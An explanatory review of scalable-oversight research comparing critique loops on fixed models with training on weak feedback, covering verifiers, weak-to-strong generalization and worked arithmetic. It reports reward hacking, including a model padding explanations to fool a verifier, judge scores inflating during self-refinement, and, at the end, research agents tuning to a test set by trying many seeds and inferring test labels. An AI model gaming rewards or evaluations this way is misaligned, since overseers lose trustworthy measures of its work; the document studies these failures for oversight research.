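# Can critique loops on a fixed model predict what training on the same feedback will do?

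## What is being compared, and what would count as a prediction?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. A common approach is to give part of the supervision to another AI model, often an older or smaller one. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish between finding a training method under which the model does best by being honest and finding a mechanism that catches false or harmful output while the model is in use. A single reviewing model can serve both purposes. Running it beside a finished model takes less compute than training on its reviews, which also changes the model itself, so it would be useful if the results of the first could predict the results of the second.

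### One reviewer, three uses

Suppose a strong language model writes programs on request and a weaker model reviews them. The request is for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The strong model's first attempt works for lists of odd length but returns the wrong number for lists of even length.

The reviewer can respond in words, for instance by advising the strong model to check lists with an even number of items. The strong model then receives the request, its first attempt and this comment in its prompt, and writes a second version. This arrangement is a critique loop, and a model or person who comments on answers in words is a critic. The loop doesn't change the strong model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine its responses. On the next request, without the comment, the model is therefore as likely as before to get even-length lists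 wrong.

The reviewer can also respond with a score. The strong model writes sixteen versions of the function, the reviewer scores each one, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 16. A verifier is anything that scores an answer, such as a reward model (a model built to output a score), a judge model with grading instructions, a rubric, or a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known outputs. The weights stay fixed here too. Selection can only return one of the sixteen versions, whereas a critique may lead the model to write a program that isn't among them.

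In the third use, developers change the strong model's weights by training it on the reviewer's comments or scores. They then test whether the model handles even-length lists without the reviewer. This is weak supervision when the reviewer is less capable than the model.

### How training uses a review

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples to imitate, such as a median function that the reviewer approved. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) in the example, given the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning works on whole answers. It shows the model what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid, whereas fine-tuning only supplies specific text to reproduce (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

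The two methods also usually differ in where the answers come from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning as learning from answers supplied from outside, and reinforcement learning with a verifier as learning from answers the current model has just produced. So in reinforcement learning the reviewer keeps getting new kinds of programs as the model changes, which never happens in a test on a fixed model.

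A widely used form of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same request and compares each score with the rest of the group. The comparison yields a number for each answer, its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Say the model writes four median functions and the verifier passes only the first, giving rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The first program's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the first program more probable and the other three less so, in proportion to these numbers. They add up to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient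 Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for every group.

If all four programs pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group yields no learning signal (*F-GRPO*, 2026). This can happen in most steps of a training run. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain access-control decisions by stating whether the policy allowed or blocked a request and which features of the request led to that decision. One of their verifiers checked only whether the model stated the right decision. The model nearly always did so already, so 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal.

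When all four median functions fail, a comment about even-length lists may still let the model repair its program inside a critique loop. But group-relative training on the four scores gets no signal, because the scores are all the same. Success in the loop would therefore be a poor predictor of what that training run does, however good the critic is.

Self-distillation can train a model on the words of a critique. The model learns to produce without some context what it would have produced with that context in its prompt. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the strong model with the critique in its prompt, and the student is a copy without the critique. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

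The measure of how far apart two such sets of probabilities lie is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new model and an original one it is

KL = Σ new(y) × ln( new(y) / original(y) )

summed over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two models answer with identical probabilities and grows as the new model favours answers that the original seldom gave. Its unit is the nat, which comes from the use of natural logarithms. If the original model wrote one particular median function a quarter of the time and the new model writes it every time, the divergence is ln 4, about 1.39 nats. Jin and colleagues use the measure to bring student and teacher together. In reinforcement learning its more common job is to record, or to limit, how far training has carried a model from its starting point.

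### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score a verifier gives. The true reward is the score a perfect judge of the intended goal would give. For the median function, the proxy might be a pass on five unit tests and the true reward a correct result on every list. If all five tests use lists of odd length, a program that fails only on lists of even length passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls such answers accepted errors, and they are not rare in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

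Selection error, the probability that a verifier picks the worse of two answers, is one measure of the verifier's quality. It is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for a coin toss. Arunkumar and colleagues measured 0.504 for their decision-only verifier when it had to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

Reward hacking is a rise in proxy reward that comes from the verifier's mistakes and not from better answers. For example, a verifier might accept 50 of 100 programs before training, 40 correct and 10 wrong, and 80 after training, which raises the proxy reward by 30 points. If 35 of those 80 are correct and 45 wrong, the true reward has fallen by 5 points. If 45 are correct and 35 wrong, the true reward has risen by 5 points, but the other 25 points of the proxy gain come from accepting more wrong programs.

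Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. The first, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), requires that optimizing an imperfect proxy lead to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it relative to the original model, as when a proxy that tracks the true reward at first stops doing so under optimization and leaves the model worse than it began. By that standard, only the first of the two imagined outcomes is a clear case. Arunkumar and colleagues produced a real case with a verifier that could not detect superfluous reasons. Its score for their model's explanations ended up at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when only three determined the decision.

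### Four different forecasts

This report compares two improvements in true quality. The in-context gain is the improvement when the critique is in the prompt and the weights are fixed. The trained gain is the improvement after training on the same feedback, measured with no feedback present.

Suppose the strong model alone solves 50 of 100 programming tasks. With comments from reviewer A in its prompt it solves 60, and with comments from reviewer B it solves 56. Developers then train one copy on A's feedback and another on B's. Working alone, the first copy solves 53 tasks and the second solves 58. Did the fixed-model test predict the outcome?

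The critique loop correctly predicted *whether training helps*, since both reviewers helped in the loop and in training. It was far off on *how much training helps*, pointing to gains of 10 tasks with reviewer A and 6 with the other, when the actual gains were 3 and 8. It was also wrong about *which reviewer is best to train on*, so a developer with money for one training run would have picked A, the worse choice. Other combinations of right and wrong predictions are possible. For example, a test that overstates every gain by the same factor gets the sizes wrong but still identifies the better reviewer.

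The remaining forecast is what kind of failure will appear. Arunkumar and colleagues saw four patterns when they trained the same model against different faulty verifiers. In some runs the model learned to pad, and in others it ran out of learning signal. Random noise in the scores reduced progress, while faults that left the ranking of answers largely intact did no harm. A developer who knows in advance that the danger is padding can watch for it, even without knowing how large the loss will be. It is not obvious how a single accuracy figure from a critique loop could show which kind of failure to expect.

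### What a fair test needs

The comparison should at least hold the model, the critic and the tasks constant, so that the only difference is whether the model's weights are updated. Experiments by Jin and colleagues show how easy it is to miss this requirement. They ran critique loops on fixed models and then trained on critiques, but for science questions they used one strong model in the loop and a different, smaller one in training. They kept the same strong model throughout only in their test of instruction-following, on the IFEval benchmark. Even there, they fine-tuned the critic on 2,500 examples before the training stage, so the critic used in training was not quite the one they had tested.

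Both methods must also receive the same feedback. A comment about even-length lists holds far more information than a score of zero. If a critique loop receives the comment and reinforcement learning receives only the score, a gap between their results may come from the difference in information rather than from training. A critique loop is therefore most naturally compared with self-distillation on the same critiques, best-of-n with reinforcement learning on the same scores, and labelled examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on those examples.

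The feedback must not depend on ground truth. If developers had the correct answers, they could train on those and would not need a weak reviewer, so a method that uses them shows little about the case that matters, where developers don't have them. Jin and colleagues trained only on critiques that led to a correct revised answer, a filter that their ordinary critique loop lacked. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained on the verdicts of a weaker judge whose weights stayed fixed, and used the true answers to mathematics problems only for measurement, except in one run that served as an upper bound.

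Measurement does need the true answers, though, as Moya and colleagues prove. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, in two worlds that differ only in which of the accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so the training record (prompts, answers, scores, even the gradients) is also the same. An alarm that relies only on this record must therefore go off as often in a run without accepted errors as in a run full of them. Gupta and Joshi accordingly recommend logging a trusted reward beside the one used for training.

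To avoid overstated results, the comparison also needs strong baselines and more than one training run. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed experiments in which models revise their own answers. They found that many started from needlessly weak first attempts, for example by allowing a web search during revision but not before. They call for the best first answers possible with the available information and, where the claim is that revision beats other methods, for comparison with strong alternatives that use similar amounts of compute. A single training run may also mislead. Arunkumar and colleagues trained with an exact verifier, changed only the random seed between runs, and reached true scores of 0.838 and 0.905 from a start of 0.731. The second gain is more than 50% larger than the first, and no forecast of the gain's size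 can be more precise than that spread.

### Why the forecast is worth having

A critique loop takes three model calls per task: an answer, a comment and a revision. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study training methods, including 100,000 for their largest single run. They observed that the field had no reliable way to identify promising methods in advance. Their solution extrapolates from the early part of a training run, so it still requires starting one. They also found that methods that look better with little compute can fall behind with more, so which reviewer is best for training may also depend on the amount of compute.

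Much of the evidence on oversight proposals comes from fixed models for this reason. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared several proposals, including debate between two models before a weaker judge, across nine tasks and about five million model calls, without training the debaters. They treated the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful each proposal would be as a training signal. They acknowledged that this gave no direct evidence about training, but thought it sensible to check the untrained case first. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their benchmark, which instructs models to simulate honest and dishonest behaviour and compares the rewards for each. Industry practice cannot fill the gap either, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports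 that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

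## What does a critique loop achieve while the weights stay fixed?

A critic's comment can lead a model to fix a wrong answer or to change a right answer to a wrong one. The loop raises accuracy only if the fixes outnumber the new errors, which depends partly on how often the model was right to begin with.

### The arithmetic of one round

One round of the loop is an answer, a comment and a revision. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate f is the share of wrong first answers that become right after revision, and the break rate b is the share of right first answers that become wrong. Accuracy after the round is

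a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the repairs. The round helps only if there are more repairs than breaks, so (1 − a)f must exceed ab. Rearranged, the condition is

f/b > a/(1 − a)

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 80 are correct, so a = 0.8, and suppose f = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The revisions fix 6 of the 20 wrong programs and break 8 of the 80 correct ones, which leaves 78 correct. The loop lowers accuracy even though the model is three times as likely to fix a wrong program as to break a correct one. To raise accuracy, the fix rate would have to be more than 4 times the break rate at a starting accuracy of 80%, and more than 19 times at 95%. A weaker model that starts with 50 correct programs and has the same two rates fixes 15, breaks 5 and ends with 60. A loop that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a stronger one, even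 if the critic is equally good in both cases.

More rounds don't change whether the loop raises or lowers accuracy. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards f/(f + b), here 75%, whether it started above or below that. The stronger model goes from 80% to 78% to 76.8%, and the weaker one from 50% to 60% to 66%. In practice the fix rate usually falls from round to round, because the loop fixes the easiest errors first.

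In many loops the model revises only the answers that the critic flags as wrong. The fix rate is then the share of wrong answers that the critic flags times the share of those that the model repairs. The break rate is the share of right answers that the critic flags by mistake times the share of those that the model spoils. If a critic flags 60% of wrong programs and 20% of right ones, and the model repairs half of the flagged wrong programs and spoils half of the flagged right ones, the fix rate is 30% and the break rate is 10%, as above. The critic's skill as a judge determines only the first factor in each product. The second depends on what the critic's comment contains and on what the model can do with it.

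### From self-correction to trained critics

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a loop in which one model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it. They reported gains on tasks ranging from dialogue to code. Later that year Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models did not improve their answers to reasoning problems by revising them without outside information, and that accuracy sometimes fell. Both results can hold because almost any dialogue reply has room for improvement, so revising it risks little, while revising a sum that is already correct cannot improve it and may introduce an error.

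Other researchers trained models specifically to find flaws. Saunders and colleagues (2022) did so for summaries, and their critics' comments helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained critics on errors in computer code. These critics caught many bugs but also reported some that weren't there, and in a loop those false reports would raise the break rate. Both teams mainly wanted to help human reviewers, and a comment that helps a person spot a flaw may not help a model fix it.

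Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found a wide gap between judging answers and correcting them. Their answering model, Qwen2.5-14B, solved 14.4% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. When it acted as its own critic, it judged answers correctly 51.8% of the time, and revision raised its score to 14.5%. Fine-tuning a critic on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model raised judging accuracy to 80.6%, but the answering model still reached only 15.0% after revision. If revision made no correct answers wrong, it fixed fewer than one in a hundred wrong ones. The critic's comments often located an error without explaining how to correct it, or merely restated the problem. The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because a critic that rejected every answer in an unselected sample would be right about 86% of the time.

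Tang and colleagues then trained the critic by reinforcement learning with two rewards. The critic earned one point for a correct verdict and, when it correctly rejected an answer, a further reward equal to the fraction of eight revisions that were correct. Accuracy after revision rose to 21.2%, so the loop fixed at least 8% of the wrong answers. An equally long run without the revision reward reached 19.6%, so most of the improvement came from the verdict reward. The benefit was smaller outside mathematics, with a gain over a single answer of about half a percentage point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

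Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded critics only by the share of revisions that a judge model preferred to the first answer, with ties counting half. For comparison, they trained other critics on the judge's preferences between critiques. They used both methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then tested the critics on answers from five models, which on average solved 42% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K benchmark at the first attempt. After revision, the average rose to 58% with the untrained critic, 61% with the critic trained on preferences between critiques, and 71% with the critic rewarded for better revisions.

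Human evaluators then compared 200 cases. They preferred the revision-trained critic's comments to those of a much larger Llama model by 50.5 percentage points (wins minus losses), but to those of a critic trained on preferred critiques by only 8.5. Revisions based on the revision-trained critic's comments won by 19.5 points against those based on Llama's comments and by 20.5 against those based on the preference-trained critic's. The preference-trained critic's comments were thus far more popular than Llama's but led to revisions of about the same quality. A developer who picks a critic by reading its comments can therefore pick badly even before training the answering model. Comments from Yu and colleagues' small critics also helped a 70-billion-parameter model more than revising without any critique did, which is encouraging for developers who later train on a weak critic's comments.

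### Three sources of gain

An answer can improve after revision for reasons other than the critic's comment. The model also gets another try, and some loops check each answer against the known correct one and stop once it is right. Only the part of the improvement caused by the comment measures the critic.

The simplest way to isolate the contribution of feedback is to ask the same model to revise without it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports this comparison for 1,000 realistic cases in which the response had a known problem. A large model resolved the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. Most of the large model's success would thus have come from revision alone. Feedback doubled the small model's success rate, since a comment helps less when the model can already find the flaw itself.

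Extra tries also have value, and majority voting uses them with little compute by having the model answer a question several times and taking the most common answer. Tang and colleagues tested majority voting on Qwen2.5-14B and on R1-Qwen-14B, a stronger model of the same size trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the percentage of problems each method solved. The critics were trained with both rewards, and Olympiad is a collection of problems from mathematical Olympiads.

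| Model and benchmark | One answer | Vote among eight answers | One critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 13.7 | 16.5 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Olympiad | 45.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | 49.1 | 61.6 | 56.3 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 67.6 | 78.7 | 72.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, Olympiad | 77.7 | 82.7 | 80.3 |

The loop beat a vote over eight answers on every benchmark for the weaker model and lost to it on every benchmark for the stronger one. The two methods use different amounts of compute. Voting takes more calls, but the critics' comments were long, averaging about 3,500 tokens for the weaker model and 8,000 for the stronger. On AIME 2025, the loop scored 7.2 points above a single answer from the stronger model but 5.3 points below the vote.

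Checking answers against the truth can produce large gains even without a critic. Someone who guesses at random each time on a four-option question, with up to ten tries and a checker that reports success, gets it right with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The check also protects answers that are already right, so the break rate drops to zero. In the example with 80 correct programs, the loop would then end at 86 instead of 78, with the same critic and model. These gains don't carry over to real use if the check is unavailable there.

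### Correct feedback that models fail to use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a truth check in *Feedback Friction* to find out how far models can get under almost ideal conditions. A model answered a question and retried up to ten times if it was wrong. Before each retry, a second model explained the mistake. This second model could see the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation revealed it. Because right answers were never revised, the experiment measured only how well models fix errors.

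When told only that its answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick ended at about 47% on AIME 2024 and 86% on GPQA. With detailed explanations, it reached 73.3% and 96.5%. Both versions had the same number of tries and the same check, so the differences of 27 and 11 points come from the information in the comments. Random guessing with ten tries at GPQA's four options would score higher than 86%. Jiang and colleagues saw a likely reason on other multiple-choice tests, where models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options.

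Even with detailed explanations, every model stayed below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the correct feedback. On AIME, the best models fell short by 15 to 25 points. Jiang and colleagues classified the remaining failures of two versions of Claude 3.7 by cause. In 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the model and the benchmark, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to act on it. The 100% figure for AIME rests on few cases because the benchmark has only 30 problems.

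The cause is unclear. Models were no more likely to resist feedback when they were confident, when the subject was familiar or when a problem needed more steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding those already known to be wrong narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models date from early 2025, and the newer ones seemed to benefit more from good feedback, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

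A forecaster could therefore explain a small in-context gain in at least two ways. The critic may have had nothing useful to offer, or the model may have failed to use good feedback. Training might fix the second problem, and Jiang and colleagues thought fine-tuning was the most promising remedy, but they lacked the computing power to test it. Self-distillation would not obviously help, because its teacher is the same model with the critique in its prompt. If the teacher doesn't use the critique, the student has nothing new to copy.

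### When the score rises and quality does not

If the critic's score is the only measure of progress, a loop can seem to work while quality stalls. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays written by human applicants. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. Three human annotators per essay scored the essays by the same rubric, without seeing earlier drafts.

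When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, the scores it gave rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after the first rewrite or later declined. GPT-4 also overrated its own essays, but human scores for its later drafts rose too.

This is reward hacking without any change to the weights. Pan and colleagues also showed each essay to a fresh copy of the judge that had not seen the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. The inflation thus came largely from the history that author and judge shared. A verifier in reinforcement learning usually scores each answer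 without seeing earlier attempts, so this failure may not appear there. Conversely, a judge that looks reliable on five rounds of essays may still fail on the unfamiliar answers that a long training run produces.

Two other groups found related problems at about the same time. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that scores inflated over repeated rounds of self-revision, which they measured mostly by comparison with automatic quality measures. Another team found that when a model rewrote tweets to increase engagement, the tweets also became more toxic. Later evidence suggests that a model's judgement of its own work isn't always so misleading. Yu and colleagues trained one critic on its own verdicts about revisions, and GPT-4 rated the resulting revisions about as highly as those from critics trained on stronger models' verdicts. Each verdict was a direct comparison of two answers, without the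 long shared conversation of the essay experiment.

### Critics on open-ended work

Research and planning often have no answer key or agreed rubric, and even the strongest models still fall short at professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the group's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. However, these models had to do the work rather than only judge it, as a critic does.

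In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured the judging step by itself. Their benchmark has 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, each labelled by an experienced researcher who was confident that one proposal was clearly better. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time, a selection error of 0.23. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, a selection error of 0.40, and no other model was distinguishable from chance.

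Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. More reasoning raised Fable 5 from 48% to 60% but did not reliably help the other models.

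The labels are less reliable than an answer key. Researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time before they discussed their ratings and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident ones. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and no web search. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time and better tools. The benchmark still gives reason to doubt loops in which a model reads a proposal once and comments on it.

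Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran before reporting the results. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human expert on each task on average, and it used experimental compute an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but experimental results give a model information that it cannot get by rereading a proposal.

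## Does training on weak labels teach what the same labels teach in a prompt?

A label such as "correct" or "incorrect" carries less information than a critique, but developers can use it in the same two ways. They can put a few labelled examples in a fixed model's prompt, or fine-tune the model on the labels. The best-known experiment on weak supervision included both.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

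In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned this teacher on correct labels, then had it label new examples, and it made some mistakes. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure the accuracy it could reach with perfect supervision.

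Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms its teacher. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the teacher's accuracy, and "trained" is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. Suppose a teacher classifies 60% of programs correctly as working or broken, the student reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is then (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

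The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained (initially trained on large amounts of text) with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when teacher and student were close in size and almost nothing when the teacher was very small. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer, which is what a reward model does.

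Burns and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to pretraining, which they argue already gives a strong model most of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to bring it out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this idea. The experiments offer some support, since larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, even though training pushed all of them to copy.

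Students still picked up some errors. When the teacher was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues got better results by adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

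A positive PGR doesn't guarantee a positive trained gain, because PGR is measured from the teacher's accuracy and the trained gain from the student's own accuracy before training. If the large model in the example could already classify 78% of programs correctly with a good prompt and no labels, training on weak labels would have lowered its accuracy by three points, despite a PGR of 0.5. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that fine-tuning models on weak answers to teach them a persona's style made them substantially less accurate than before, and that worse answers lowered accuracy more.

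### Five weak labels in the prompt

Burns and colleagues also left the student's weights fixed and put five examples with the teacher's labels in its prompt. They averaged the results over seven of the language tasks. Small students did much worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning on weak labels. For the largest students, the prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the extra confidence term usually did better than both.

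A developer who relied on the prompt test would therefore have rejected weak labels for small students that could learn from them, and would have predicted the results for the largest students much more accurately. The test was better at comparing teachers, since stronger teachers produced better results both in the prompt and in training. But these teachers differed enormously in size, which made them easy to rank, so this result is little evidence that the test can help a developer choose between two critics of similar quality.

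The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the prompt held five labels while fine-tuning used a whole training set. Five examples may do little more than show a large model what kind of answer to give. Even with no examples, large models did much better than small ones, so much of their success with the prompt may not have come from the labels.

How closely prompting matches fine-tuning in large models may also depend on the tasks. Burns and colleagues suspect that their models had seen many of these tasks in some form during pretraining, and that this helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. On a task without precedent in human writing, prompting might then be much less effective than training. Training can at least work where prompting is impossible. In one of their experiments, an old image classifier supervised a newer vision model that takes no prompts and had seen no labels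 in pretraining, and the newer model became considerably more accurate than the classifier.

Training on weak labels can also improve a model more than its answers show. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe reached 72% accuracy on the original large models and 78% on copies fine-tuned on weak labels, noticeably higher than the accuracy of those copies' own answers. Fine-tuning the large models on correct labels gave 82%.

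*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* describes a method that combines prompting and training. The strong model sees weakly labelled examples in its prompt and writes improved answers, and developers then fine-tune it on those answers. In the persona task, models trained on the improved answers stayed close to or exceeded their original accuracy. On two sets of mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to surpass any of its three weak teachers after training on their raw answers, but its reasoning got better after training on the improved ones. In these experiments, the model picked up fewer mistakes from weak examples when it saw them in its prompt than when it trained on them.

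### One supervisor, two ways to train

Training results depend on the method as well as the labels. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used a small model to supervise a larger one on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. They first fine-tuned the larger model on example answers written by the small one. The larger model then outperformed the small one but stayed well below its own ceiling. Next, they had the small model compare pairs of answers and tried two ways of using those comparisons to improve the larger model further.

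The first was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A setting called β controls how strongly training penalizes KL divergence from the starting model. DPO brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the student worse, though it helped on the mathematics problems when a perfect judge replaced the small model. With unreliable comparisons, a low β let the student learn the judge's mistakes, while a high β kept it too close to a starting model that had already learned the errors in the example answers.

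The second method, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the training data. Ye and colleagues split the example answers into two halves and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Each model then answered the questions from the other half, because on questions from its own half it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had learned. The small model compared each new answer with the existing one, and Ye and colleagues replaced the existing answer if the new one won, changing at most 15% of the examples per round. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on the revised data and repeated the process.

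A rough calculation shows why even a poor judge can improve the data. Suppose that for 50 questions exactly one of the two answers is right, the old one for 20 and the new one for 30. A judge with a selection error of 0.3 picks the right answer for 35 of them, so the number of correct examples rises from 20 to 35. If the old answer were right for 30 and the new one for 20, the same judge would raise the number only from 30 to 35, and a judge with an error of 0.4 would leave it at 30. Ye and colleagues' claim that any judge who is right more than half the time improves the data is therefore true if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones.

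Label refinement beat DPO in all four pairings of models and tasks. It also moved the student further from its starting point, because each round trained a fresh copy that didn't inherit the previous student's errors. Performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without consulting the judge, so the judge's comparisons were necessary.

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people working under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. Label refinement again did best. However, the results most resembled those of the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the time limit probably did not make the workers' judgements very unreliable. They also tested only DPO, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model may behave differently.

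Measuring the small model's selection error on fixed answers would not have revealed this difference between the methods. With label refinement, though, a developer who knows the true answers to a sample of the questions can check whether the revised data is more accurate before training again.

### How many labels, and for which student?

Several later studies examine why training on weak labels sometimes stops helping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the teacher's quality to derive limits on the student's error, and concludes that developers should avoid training the student for too long. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student's advantage is greatest with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples. It also cites work by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) on real language models, in which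 adding more labels eventually eliminated the advantage even when the student was much larger than the teacher. Putting five labels in a prompt doesn't show at what point more training labels stop helping.

*Trust Functions* (2026) proposes keeping bad labels out of training by learning when to trust the teacher's labels. This is partly because confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the student is given examples unlike those the teacher was trained on.

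The same supervision can also succeed or fail depending on what the student model could do beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments with few examples, noisy rewards, and rewards computed without reference answers. Some models quickly earned high rewards but had memorized answers, and their written reasoning didn't support their conclusions. Fine-tuning these models on explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning enabled them to generalize in all three settings.

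The highest PGR so far came from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

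The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, or worked out test labels from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents hadn't worked on. The best method improved on the human-tuned ones in both. The other worked for mathematics but failed for coding, where the untrained student's judgements, which it relied on, were much weaker.

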